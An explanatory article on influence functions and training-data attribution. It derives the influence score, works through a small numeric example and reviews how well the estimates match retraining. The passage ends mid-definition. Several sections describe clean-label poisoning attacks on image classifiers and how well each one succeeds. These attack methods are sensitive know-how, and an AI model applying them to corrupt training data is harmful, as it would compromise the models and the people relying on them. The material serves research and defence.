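# Influence functions and perturbation tests for finding fragile points in neural networks

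## What influence and fragility mean for a neural network

Influence functions and perturbation tests are methods for finding out what a neural network's predictions depend on. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm starts with arbitrary values for the parameters and adjusts them until the network's outputs on a collection of labelled examples mostly match the labels. A trained network may have millions of parameters, and reading through them reveals very little about why it labelled a particular photograph "fish".

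A network's prediction depends on both its training data and its input, so it can be fragile in two ways. Suppose a network labels a photograph "fish". The label might change if the network were retrained without a few of its training photographs, or if someone altered a patch of the input photograph and left the network as it is. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise distinguishes the training examples that drive a prediction from the input perturbations that change it. A prediction can be fragile in one way but not the other. For example, it may depend on a few odd training photographs yet stay the same under any modest change to the input's pixels.

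A prediction is fragile at a point, such as a training example or a pixel, if a small change there changes the prediction a lot. Attackers can exploit fragility to changes in either the input or the training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it at test time, after training is over. Data poisoning happens at training time, when an attacker changes or adds training data to alter how the resulting model behaves. Zhao notes that a poisoner may want to lower overall accuracy or implant a backdoor, which stays inactive until an input carries a particular trigger.

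All of this relies on the loss, its gradients and its Hessian. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z=(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label. Training seeks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples. A gradient lists a function's rates of change, one for each variable. The gradient with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the effect on the loss of a small change to each parameter, and the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the effect of a small change to each pixel. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. It describes the curvature of that loss, or how steeply it climbs as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction.

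### Origins in statistics

Statisticians studied how much one data point matters long before anyone studied this in neural networks. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) uses what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how well the estimator withstands small disturbances in the data. To calculate this derivative, we mix a tiny fraction $t$ of extra data, all with the value $x$, into the distribution, divide the resulting change in the estimate by $t$, and let $t$ shrink to zero. For an average, the result is $x$ minus the average. This has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can move the average arbitrarily far.

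*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) examines how deleting an observation entirely changes a regression. Fitting the full data and then refitting without each of the $n$ observations in turn would take $n+1$ regressions, but Cook showed that one is enough. The change in the fitted coefficients can be calculated from the observation's residual (the gap between the observed and fitted values) and its leverage $v$, which measures how unusual its explanatory variables are. The formula includes the factor $1/(1-v)$. Neither quantity alone is a good guide to influence. In Cook's example, a point with a residual of one standard error and a leverage of 0.9 has the same overall impact as a point with a residual of 5.2 standard errors and a leverage of 0.25.

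He also tried the measure on a well-known set of American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The results show that an influential point is not the same thing as an outlier. The year 1951 mattered most to the fit, although 1956 had the largest residual (scaled by its standard error) and 1951 did not have the highest leverage either.

Deletion is a crude test of influence because it treats an observation as either fully trustworthy or worthless. Cook's *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986) therefore considered small perturbations of any part of a statistical model, such as the weight on a case or the values of the explanatory variables. The paper uses the drop in likelihood to measure how far the fit moves, and the curvature of that drop around the unperturbed model to measure local influence. One of its figures plots two cases whose deletion would affect the fit equally, though the analysis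 is clearly more sensitive to a slight reweighting of one than of the other.

Machine learning researchers made little use of these tools until *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to apply them to models with many parameters.

### Deriving the influence function

The quantity people usually want is the leave-one-out effect: the actual change in a prediction or a loss when one removes a single training example and retrains the model. For the loss at a test example it is

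$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters learned without $z$. Computing it for every training example means training $n+1$ models. There is a further difficulty, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out in their survey of the field. Training a modern network involves chance, for instance in the starting values, and two runs on identical data can disagree about a test input. The effect of one missing example can drown in that variation unless one averages over many runs.

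An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. It is a first-order estimate of how the parameters or the loss would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Write $R(\theta)$ for the average training loss and give the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise

$$R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

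$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

For small $\epsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Call the difference $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and expand the condition around $\hat\theta$:

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta.$$

Two terms drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ already minimised the training loss. The product $\epsilon\nabla^2 L\,\Delta$ is negligible because $\Delta$ is itself about as small as $\epsilon$, which makes the product of order $\epsilon^2$. Solving for what remains gives

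$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

So the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight. The last step is the chain rule. The loss at a test example changes at the rate of its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move, and the product is the influence score:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

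A positive score means that more weight on $z$ raises the loss at the test example, so $z$ is harmful to that prediction, while a negative score means that $z$ is helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, but Hammoudeh and Lowd use positive values for helpful examples, so readers have to check the convention in each paper. Removing an example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal{I}/n$, and removing a harmful example should lower the loss.

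The easiest place to see what makes an example influential is logistic regression, a simple classifier for which Koh and Liang write out the full score. Apart from the labels, the score depends on how similar the training and test inputs are, how badly the model does on each, and the inverse Hessian. Poorly fitted examples have more influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so an example can shift the parameters more in a direction that the other examples hardly constrain.

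That last factor, the inverse Hessian, can change whether a training example is scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores for a test image of a 7. Many of the harmful training images were also 7s, but when the inverse Hessian was left out, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

For a network with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, which is too many to store when $p$ is in the millions. Koh and Liang instead approximate the vector $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ directly, using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They compute this vector once per test example, then take its dot product with each training gradient to get all the scores.

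The same argument covers a training example that someone alters instead of removing. Replace the input $x$ by $x+\delta$, which means taking weight $1/n$ away from the old version and giving it to the new one. For a small $\delta$ the parameters move by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\left[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\delta.$$

The bracket holds mixed derivatives, which measure how changing each pixel of the training image changes the image's effect on each parameter. Multiplying by the test gradient gives the effect of each pixel change on the test loss. (Koh and Liang omit the factor $1/n$ when they define this quantity but include it when they compute it.) A poisoner can use the formula to decide how to alter the image, and Koh and Liang based a training-set attack on it.

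Self-influence is the influence of a training example on the loss at that same example, $-\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. When the Hessian is positive definite, self-influence is never positive, because extra weight on an example cannot raise the model's loss on it. Its magnitude is large for examples the model fits only because it was trained on them. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that two research groups independently defined memorisation as this kind of quantity.

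Influence functions can help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random tenth of the 4,147 emails used to train a logistic regression spam classifier. They then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than ordering the emails by training loss or at random.

Each step of the derivation relies on an assumption. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes only if training has converged to a minimum. The expansion requires a twice-differentiable loss. The inverse $H^{-1}$ must also exist, and the usual condition is that the Hessian $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the training loss curves upward in every direction away from $\hat\theta$. When the Hessian does not meet this condition, the common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to its diagonal, but the result then describes a slightly different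 problem. Deep networks generally violate these assumptions, and experiments are needed to determine how much that matters.

### A worked example with four numbers

The estimate can be inaccurate even when every assumption holds. For example, a model that predicts the same value $\theta$ for every example, with $\theta$ as its only parameter, can be fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the best fit is the average, 4. The gradient for an example $z$ is $\theta - z$, and the Hessian is 1.

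For the example 10, the gradient is $4-10=-6$, so the fit moves at a rate of $+6$ per unit of extra weight. Hampel's derivative for an average gives the same number, $10-4$. Removing the example means setting $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, so the predicted change in the fit is $-1.5$. The true change is $-2$, because the fit drops from 4 to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

For a test value of 2, the gradient is $4-2=2$, and the influence score of the example 10 is $-(2)(1)(-6)=12$. The score is positive, so the example is harmful, and removing it should change the test loss by $-12/4=-3$. The loss actually falls from 2 to 0, a change of $-2$. The predicted change is impossible because it would make the loss negative.

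Two separate errors occur here. The estimated change in the fit is too small because the formula assumes an infinitesimal change to the data, and removing the 10 takes away a quarter of it. The removal lowers the curvature from 1 to $\tfrac34$, but the formula still divides by the old curvature. Cook's factor $1/(1-v)$, where $v$ is the leverage of the removed point, corrects this. Each of four numbers in an average has leverage $\tfrac14$, so the corrected estimate is $-1.5$ divided by $\tfrac34$, which is exactly $-2$.

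The other error arises because the chain rule replaces the curved test loss with a straight line. Along that line, which has slope 2, the true move of $-2$ would lower the loss by 4, but the actual loss falls by only 2. For the example 10, the two errors partly cancel because the formula underestimates the move and overestimates how much the move lowers the loss. The other three examples show that this does not always happen.

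| Example removed | Influence score at test value 2 | Predicted change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | −4 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | +12 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The signs and the order from most harmful to most helpful are all correct. But someone looking for the example with the largest effect in either direction would pick example 10, when the correct answer is example 1.

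The estimate's error shrinks as the dataset grows. For an average of $n$ numbers, the estimate falls short by a fraction $1/n$, which is 25% here and 0.1% for a thousand numbers. This is less reassuring for neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. In linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so they are small on average only when the data points far outnumber the coefficients.

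Moving an example is a milder change than deleting it. If the 10 becomes $10+d$, the mixed derivative is $-1$ and the formula predicts that the fit shifts by $d/4$. This prediction is exact for any $d$, because there are still four numbers, the curvature has not changed, and an average is linear in each of its values. The test loss is still curved, so its predicted change of $d/2$ leaves out a further $d^2/32$.

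Self-influence also behaves as the definition suggests. It is $-36$ for the 10, $-9$ for the 1, $-4$ for the 2 and $-1$ for the 3. The model fits the 10 badly even when trained on it, but removing it from the training set makes the fit much worse, raising the loss on the 10 from 18 to 32.

### Small changes to many pixels

The corresponding tool for the input is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is simpler because nothing needs retraining. For an image, this gradient has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. A saliency map gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a score meant to show how much the prediction depends on it. The most basic saliency map uses the absolute value of each gradient entry as the score.

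A linear model shows how such a gradient relates to an attack. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "fish". The gradient is then the list of weights. Let every weight be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and take an image with a total of 0.5.

No single pixel has much influence here, since turning one from black to white moves the total by only 0.01. But an attacker can shift all 10,000 pixels at once, each by a hundredth of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the total. Each pixel then contributes $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$, so together they lower the total by 1, to $-0.5$. The label flips, though a person would hardly see a difference. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the total by only about 0.01, because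 the contributions mostly cancel. The attack works because it uses the sign of the gradient at every pixel. Its effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

The saliency map for this model is a uniform grey and shows no fragile point, yet the prediction is fragile. Suppose we instead give 100 of the pixels weights of $+1$ or $-1$ and the rest a weight of zero. The map is then bright at those 100 pixels. The attack with tiny changes works exactly as well as before, since the sizes of the weights still add up to 100. But changing a single bright pixel from one extreme to the other can now move the total by 1 and flip the label. Flipping the label this way in the original model would have required changing more than 50 pixels. Whether a saliency map marks the places an attacker can use therefore depends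 on whether the limit is on the size of each change or on the number of pixels changed.

In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so these sums are accurate only for small changes to the image. Blacking out a pixel completely may change the label even if the gradient at that pixel is near zero. Perturbation tests can detect this because they make the change and run the network again, but they require a separate run for every change.

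## Koh and Liang's attack on a dog and fish classifier

In 2017 Koh and Liang made an invisible change to one photograph in a training set of 1,800. An image classifier retrained on that set then mislabelled a test photograph it had previously labelled correctly. This worked for more than half of the test photographs they tried. The attack relies on influence scores, and much of their paper is about computing those scores efficiently and checking their accuracy.

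### Computing the scores

With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, building and inverting the Hessian $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by using Hessian-vector products to approximate $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once per test example. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. A program can compute it by differentiating the gradient along $v$, without writing out $H$.

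The conjugate gradient method uses these products to turn the inversion into a minimization. If $v$ is the test gradient, the function $\tfrac12 t^\top Ht - v^\top t$ has the gradient $Ht-v$, so its minimum is at $t=H^{-1}v$, the vector we want. Each step requires one product $Ht$. An exact answer takes $p$ steps, though a good approximation usually takes fewer. Every step, however, goes through all $n$ training examples.

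For large datasets Koh and Liang prefer a random method, which they adapted from work by Agarwal and colleagues in 2016. It starts from the series

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$$

If $H$ were the single number 0.5, the terms would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, or $1/0.5$. The series converges only if the curvature is not too large, so they scale the loss down where necessary. To add up the terms, they start with $u_0=v$ and repeat

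$$u_j = v + (I-H_j)\,u_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. A single example is a poor substitute for the whole dataset, but the errors average out. They run $t$ steps, repeat the whole procedure $r$ times and take the mean.

Scoring every training example against one test example then takes on the order of $np+rtp$ operations. One of their models had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, and they used $r=10$ and $t=5{,}000$. Ignoring constant factors, that comes to about 0.8 billion operations, compared with nearly 4 trillion for building and inverting the Hessian. The ten runs drew 50,000 examples in total, fewer than the dataset contains. Even a single run picked out the most influential images, although its scores were noisier.

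### Checking the scores against retraining

That model was a logistic regression classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Koh and Liang chose a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest scores, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely. Logistic regression satisfies the assumptions behind the formula, so the match mainly shows that removing one image out of 55,000 is a small enough change for a first-order estimate.

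They also tested a case that breaks the assumptions, a convolutional network, which passes small filters across an image. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. Koh and Liang explain that the scores can still be useful when training is incomplete. Away from a minimum, the remaining gradient would move the parameters further, but in roughly the same way whichever example gets extra weight, so it does not affect comparisons between examples.

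This is weak evidence about large networks. The network had only 2,616 parameters, fewer than its training images, because repeatedly retraining a larger one would have taken too much computation. After removing an image, Koh and Liang trained for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch. This avoids much of the random variation between training runs.

The last check concerned losses with a kink. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is large when the model is confidently right. This loss falls in a straight line until $s=1$ and is zero after that. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian does not reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the formula greatly overestimated the influence of individual images.

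Koh and Liang kept the trained model but calculated the scores with a smooth curve, $t\log(1+e^{(1-s)/t})$, which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. The scores' correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.95 at $t=0.001$ and 0.91 at $t=0.1$. Many neural networks have components with similar kinks, and the result suggests that smoothing them for the calculation may be enough.

### Tracing errors to training examples

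The scores can help a developer find out why a model makes a particular mistake. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom three had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the trained model misclassified many children in the test set.

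Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and scored the training data, the four children in it were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned to hospital helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it. Koh and Liang then examined the effect of each feature of those four patients and found that the child marker accounted for much of the influence. They had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for, but calculating the scores did not require that knowledge.

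Koh and Liang also search for flipped labels in spam data by ranking emails by self-influence, which requires neither a known mistake nor test data. Ranking by training loss can miss a mislabelled email that the model has fit, because its loss is low, but its self-influence may still be large. The filter's test accuracy also recovered faster with the self-influence ranking than with the loss ranking, averaged over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

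### Changing one training photograph

Koh and Liang used 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was Inception v3, a deep network that others had already trained. It describes each image internally with 2,048 numbers called features. Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last, so retraining could change only how the network used those features to choose a label.

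Koh and Liang first used influence scores to compare the Inception classifier with a support vector machine that classifies images by their pixels. Both models correctly labelled a photograph of a clownfish. For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the photograph in pixel space, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Two models can therefore give the same correct answer while depending on different training examples.

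The attack uses the version of the influence function that applies to altered training images. In each of 100 rounds, Koh and Liang moved every pixel of a training photograph a small step in the direction that should raise the loss on the chosen test photograph, limited the total change so that it stayed invisible, and retrained the last layer. The altered photograph kept its correct label.

Before the attack the classifier was right about 591 of 600 test photographs. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately:

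| Training photographs altered | Test photographs flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

Koh and Liang describe an invisible change as one that leaves the image's 8-bit representation the same. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so, taken literally, saving the altered photograph this way would erase the change. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), however, describe Koh and Liang's limit as 2 of these steps in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, and a change of that size would survive saving. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to plant such a photograph on a website, but it doesn't affect whether the classifier is fragile.

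### Why so small a change was enough

The attack changed the photographs' pixels by less than 1% of the average pixel distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Their Inception features moved by about the average distance in feature space, because the frozen layers amplified the change, as they do with adversarial examples.

Koh and Liang also observed that the attack moves the training image in a direction of low variance, along which the other training images hardly differ. Many such directions exist because 1,800 images cannot span a space of 2,048 dimensions. No training image has a component in at least 248 independent directions, so the data don't determine the classifier's weights along them. If an attacker gives one training photograph a component in such a direction, that photograph can largely determine the corresponding weight, which then affects the prediction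 for any test photograph with a component in the same direction. The attack finds these directions through the inverse Hessian, which is largest where the training loss is flattest. Because the attack relies on these directions, Koh and Liang expected it to become harder as the training set grows.

Altering ambiguous or mislabelled training photographs worked best. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the model's confidence in its label. The model was least confident about a training photograph containing both a dog and a fish, at 77%, and the next lowest confidence was 90%. Other things being equal, the first photograph therefore had more than twice the influence of any other. Koh and Liang altered it to attack 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and places, and this single change flipped the model's predictions for 16 of them.

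In this experiment, the training examples that most influence the model are also the ones most worth attacking. Koh and Liang suggest that developers could use the size of the pixel influences to measure how vulnerable a model is.

### An earlier attack on support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) had already used the mathematics of this attack in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They copied an image of a handwritten digit, gave the copy the wrong label and added it to the training data. They then adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's loss on a separate set of images, recomputing the classifier each time.

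Biggio and colleagues chose each step using the conditions that the best possible boundary must satisfy. Because these conditions must still hold after the added image moves slightly, they determine how the boundary shifts, as long as the same training points continue to define the margin. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their own attack is mathematically equivalent, although Biggio and colleagues derived theirs without mentioning influence.

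They tested three pairs of digits. In the runs they illustrate, adding one image to a training set of 100 raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label without adjusting the pixels did much less damage. But the changes to the pixels were easy to see. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The attack also made the classifier worse overall, which its owner would probably notice. Koh and Liang's contribution was to leave the label correct, hide the change and affect only a chosen photograph.

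### Attacks on networks that train every layer

Freezing Inception made the attack much easier. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so the loss has no separate local minima and the influence formula works well. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, therefore describe the attack as one on a logistic classifier that stands in for the network. The deep layers amplified the altered pixels but were not retrained on them. The 57% figure combines 335 separate attacks, each with its own altered training set. The attacker also had to know the target photograph, the network and the rest of the training data.

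Nor was 57% the limit of what an attacker could do. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the dog and fish task without influence functions. They took a photograph $b$ from one class and a target $t$ from the other, and looked for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert x-b\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ gives the network's features. The result looks like $b$ to a person but has nearly the same features as $t$. Since it has the label of $b$, training on it pulls the target into the wrong class. Adding one such image worked for all 1,099 targets and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

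The comparison is not exact, because Shafahi and colleagues added an image made for the attack, while Koh and Liang altered one already in the training set. Even so, many test photographs that survived the influence-based attack were probably just as fragile as the others. Shafahi and colleagues attribute their perfect score to the last layer having more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), which lets it fit any label.

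Networks were harder to poison when all their layers were trained. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters by tracing its training steps backwards to find the effect of each added image. Adding ten poisoned digits to 1,000 training images barely changed the network's error rate. The same procedure raised the error rate of a logistic regression model from 2% to 4.3%.

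Shafahi and colleagues found a reason for this resistance when they trained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The attack exploited a weakness in the early layers, which initially gave the poisoned image almost the same features as the target. Retraining corrected this weakness, so the poisoned image returned to its own class while the target stayed where it was.

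To prevent this, they used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. When the target was an aeroplane, it succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% on those the network was least sure about, so uncertainty made the target easier to attack as well. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, reported success rates above 50% against unknown networks after poisoning 1% of the training data.

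Those of these attacks on deeper layers that succeeded all began with a network already trained on clean data. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) was the first to succeed with invisible changes and correct labels against deep networks trained from random starting values. This is difficult because the attacker must choose images by their effect on parameters that do not exist until training ends. An influence function avoids this problem by assuming that training will end close to the old minimum. Huang and colleagues instead simulated two training steps on the poisoned data and differentiated through them. They averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, because poisons made for a single network failed on new ones.

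When they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. When they tried the feature-matching method of Shafahi and colleagues in the same setting, it never worked.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made such attacks cheap enough for the full ImageNet collection, with more than a million training images. They altered the poisons so that the gradient of the training loss on them points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. Ordinary training on the poisons then also teaches the mistake. Apart from scaling, this alignment is the influence score without the inverse Hessian. Leaving it out is reasonable here, because the Hessian describes the curvature around one trained network, and a network trained from a new random start will end up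 somewhere else. (Infusion, a method from 2026, returned to influence functions for editing training data.)

Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps, and made a newly trained network mislabel the target 80% of the time. Koh and Liang's single photograph made up a similar share of their data, 0.056%, but the same share of ImageNet is more than 500 photographs.

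The success rate depends heavily on the conditions. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same pixel limit and 1% of the data poisoned, the strongest version of the attack averaged 41% across three kinds of network. Four older attacks averaged less than 3%.

Koh and Liang had hoped that a defender might catch poisoned images by examining their features, where the changes are large, but this did not work against the newer attack. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisons were spread among the clean images in feature space, and filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one example, offered some protection. But reducing the attack's success below 15% on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points.

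## Checking influence estimates against retraining

To test influence scores, researchers retrain a model a few dozen times, each time leaving out one training example, and compare the actual changes in test loss with the estimates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only their order. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Researchers often prefer the Spearman correlation because they mainly want to know which examples matter most.

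Influence estimates for Koh and Liang's small convolutional network agreed well with the results of retraining. Later researchers found much worse agreement in larger networks, and they disagreed about whether the estimates or the retraining test was at fault.

### Results for larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. Their networks were small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out errors from approximating its inverse. They checked the influence estimates for about a sixth of the training examples against retraining, using the test flower with the highest loss.

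Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97, compared with 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping, and the estimated parameter changes were much further from the real ones. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening it to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The curvature of the loss rose with depth, which Basu and colleagues think makes a first-order estimate less accurate.

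They then moved to image classifiers. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with a middling loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. These are the Spearman correlations, with the smallest network first:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
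|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network, which has 2,600 parameters and is the same kind that Koh and Liang used, is the only one with good estimates for both MNIST test images. LeNet has 44,000 parameters, and its estimates are already much worse. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five did better without it on CIFAR-10, so it does not help reliably.

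Even for the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and nobody can tell without retraining whether it is high for a given image. The correlation was also much lower for training images with modest scores than for those with the highest, though this matters less to someone who only wants the few most influential examples.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15 for two random test photographs. Basu and colleagues had retrained for two epochs (passes through the data) after removing each image. When they trained for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one of the test photographs and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing a single training image would probably change the loss far less than either amount. The retraining results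 were therefore unreliable, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

### Problems with the test

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. It found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and pointed out that Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests. But its results on larger image datasets were similar to theirs. Only a small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and accuracy dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. The objection therefore casts doubt on the trend within Iris, but not on the poor results for large networks.

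They also showed that a Spearman correlation can mislead. The estimates for an Iris network and an MNIST network both had a correlation of 0.85 with the true changes, but the Iris estimates matched those changes while the MNIST estimates were far off. The Spearman correlation ignores the size of the changes. In the worked example with four numbers, it would have been 1 even though every prediction was wrong.

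To save computation, researchers usually continue training from the existing parameters after removing an example, as Koh and Liang did. When Epifano and colleagues plotted the test loss during this continued training, the MNIST network's loss made sudden jumps, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. The influence formula assumes that the network stays near that minimum. Epifano and colleagues concluded that some of the apparent fragility of influence functions may come from the way researchers validate them.

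### What influence functions approximate instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between the influence estimate and full retraining into five parts. They started with full retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the estimate.

The first part, the warm-start gap, arises because full retraining starts again from the original initial values, while an influence function describes a small move away from the trained parameters. If the loss has a single minimum, the starting point makes no difference. But if a model's output depends on two parameters $a$ and $b$ only through their sum, the data can determine $a+b$ but not $a$ or $b$, so their final values depend on where training starts. In networks with more parameters than training examples, the data leave many combinations of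 parameters undetermined in this way.

The proximity gap comes from damping. A damping constant $\lambda$ has the same effect as a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ for moving away from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. The damped estimate therefore describes a model kept near $\hat\theta$, a restriction that retraining doesn't impose.

The non-convergence gap arises because people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Suppose we fit the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 as before, but stop at 5 instead of 4. If we then remove the 10 and train to the end, the fit moves to 2, a change of −3. But further training on all four numbers would have moved it by −1 anyway, so only −2 comes from removing the 10.

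The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. Linearization error comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line, and solver error comes from not computing the inverse-Hessian product exactly.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that already includes the first three parts, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at the point where training stopped. The PBRF for removing an example $z$ gives the parameters that minimize

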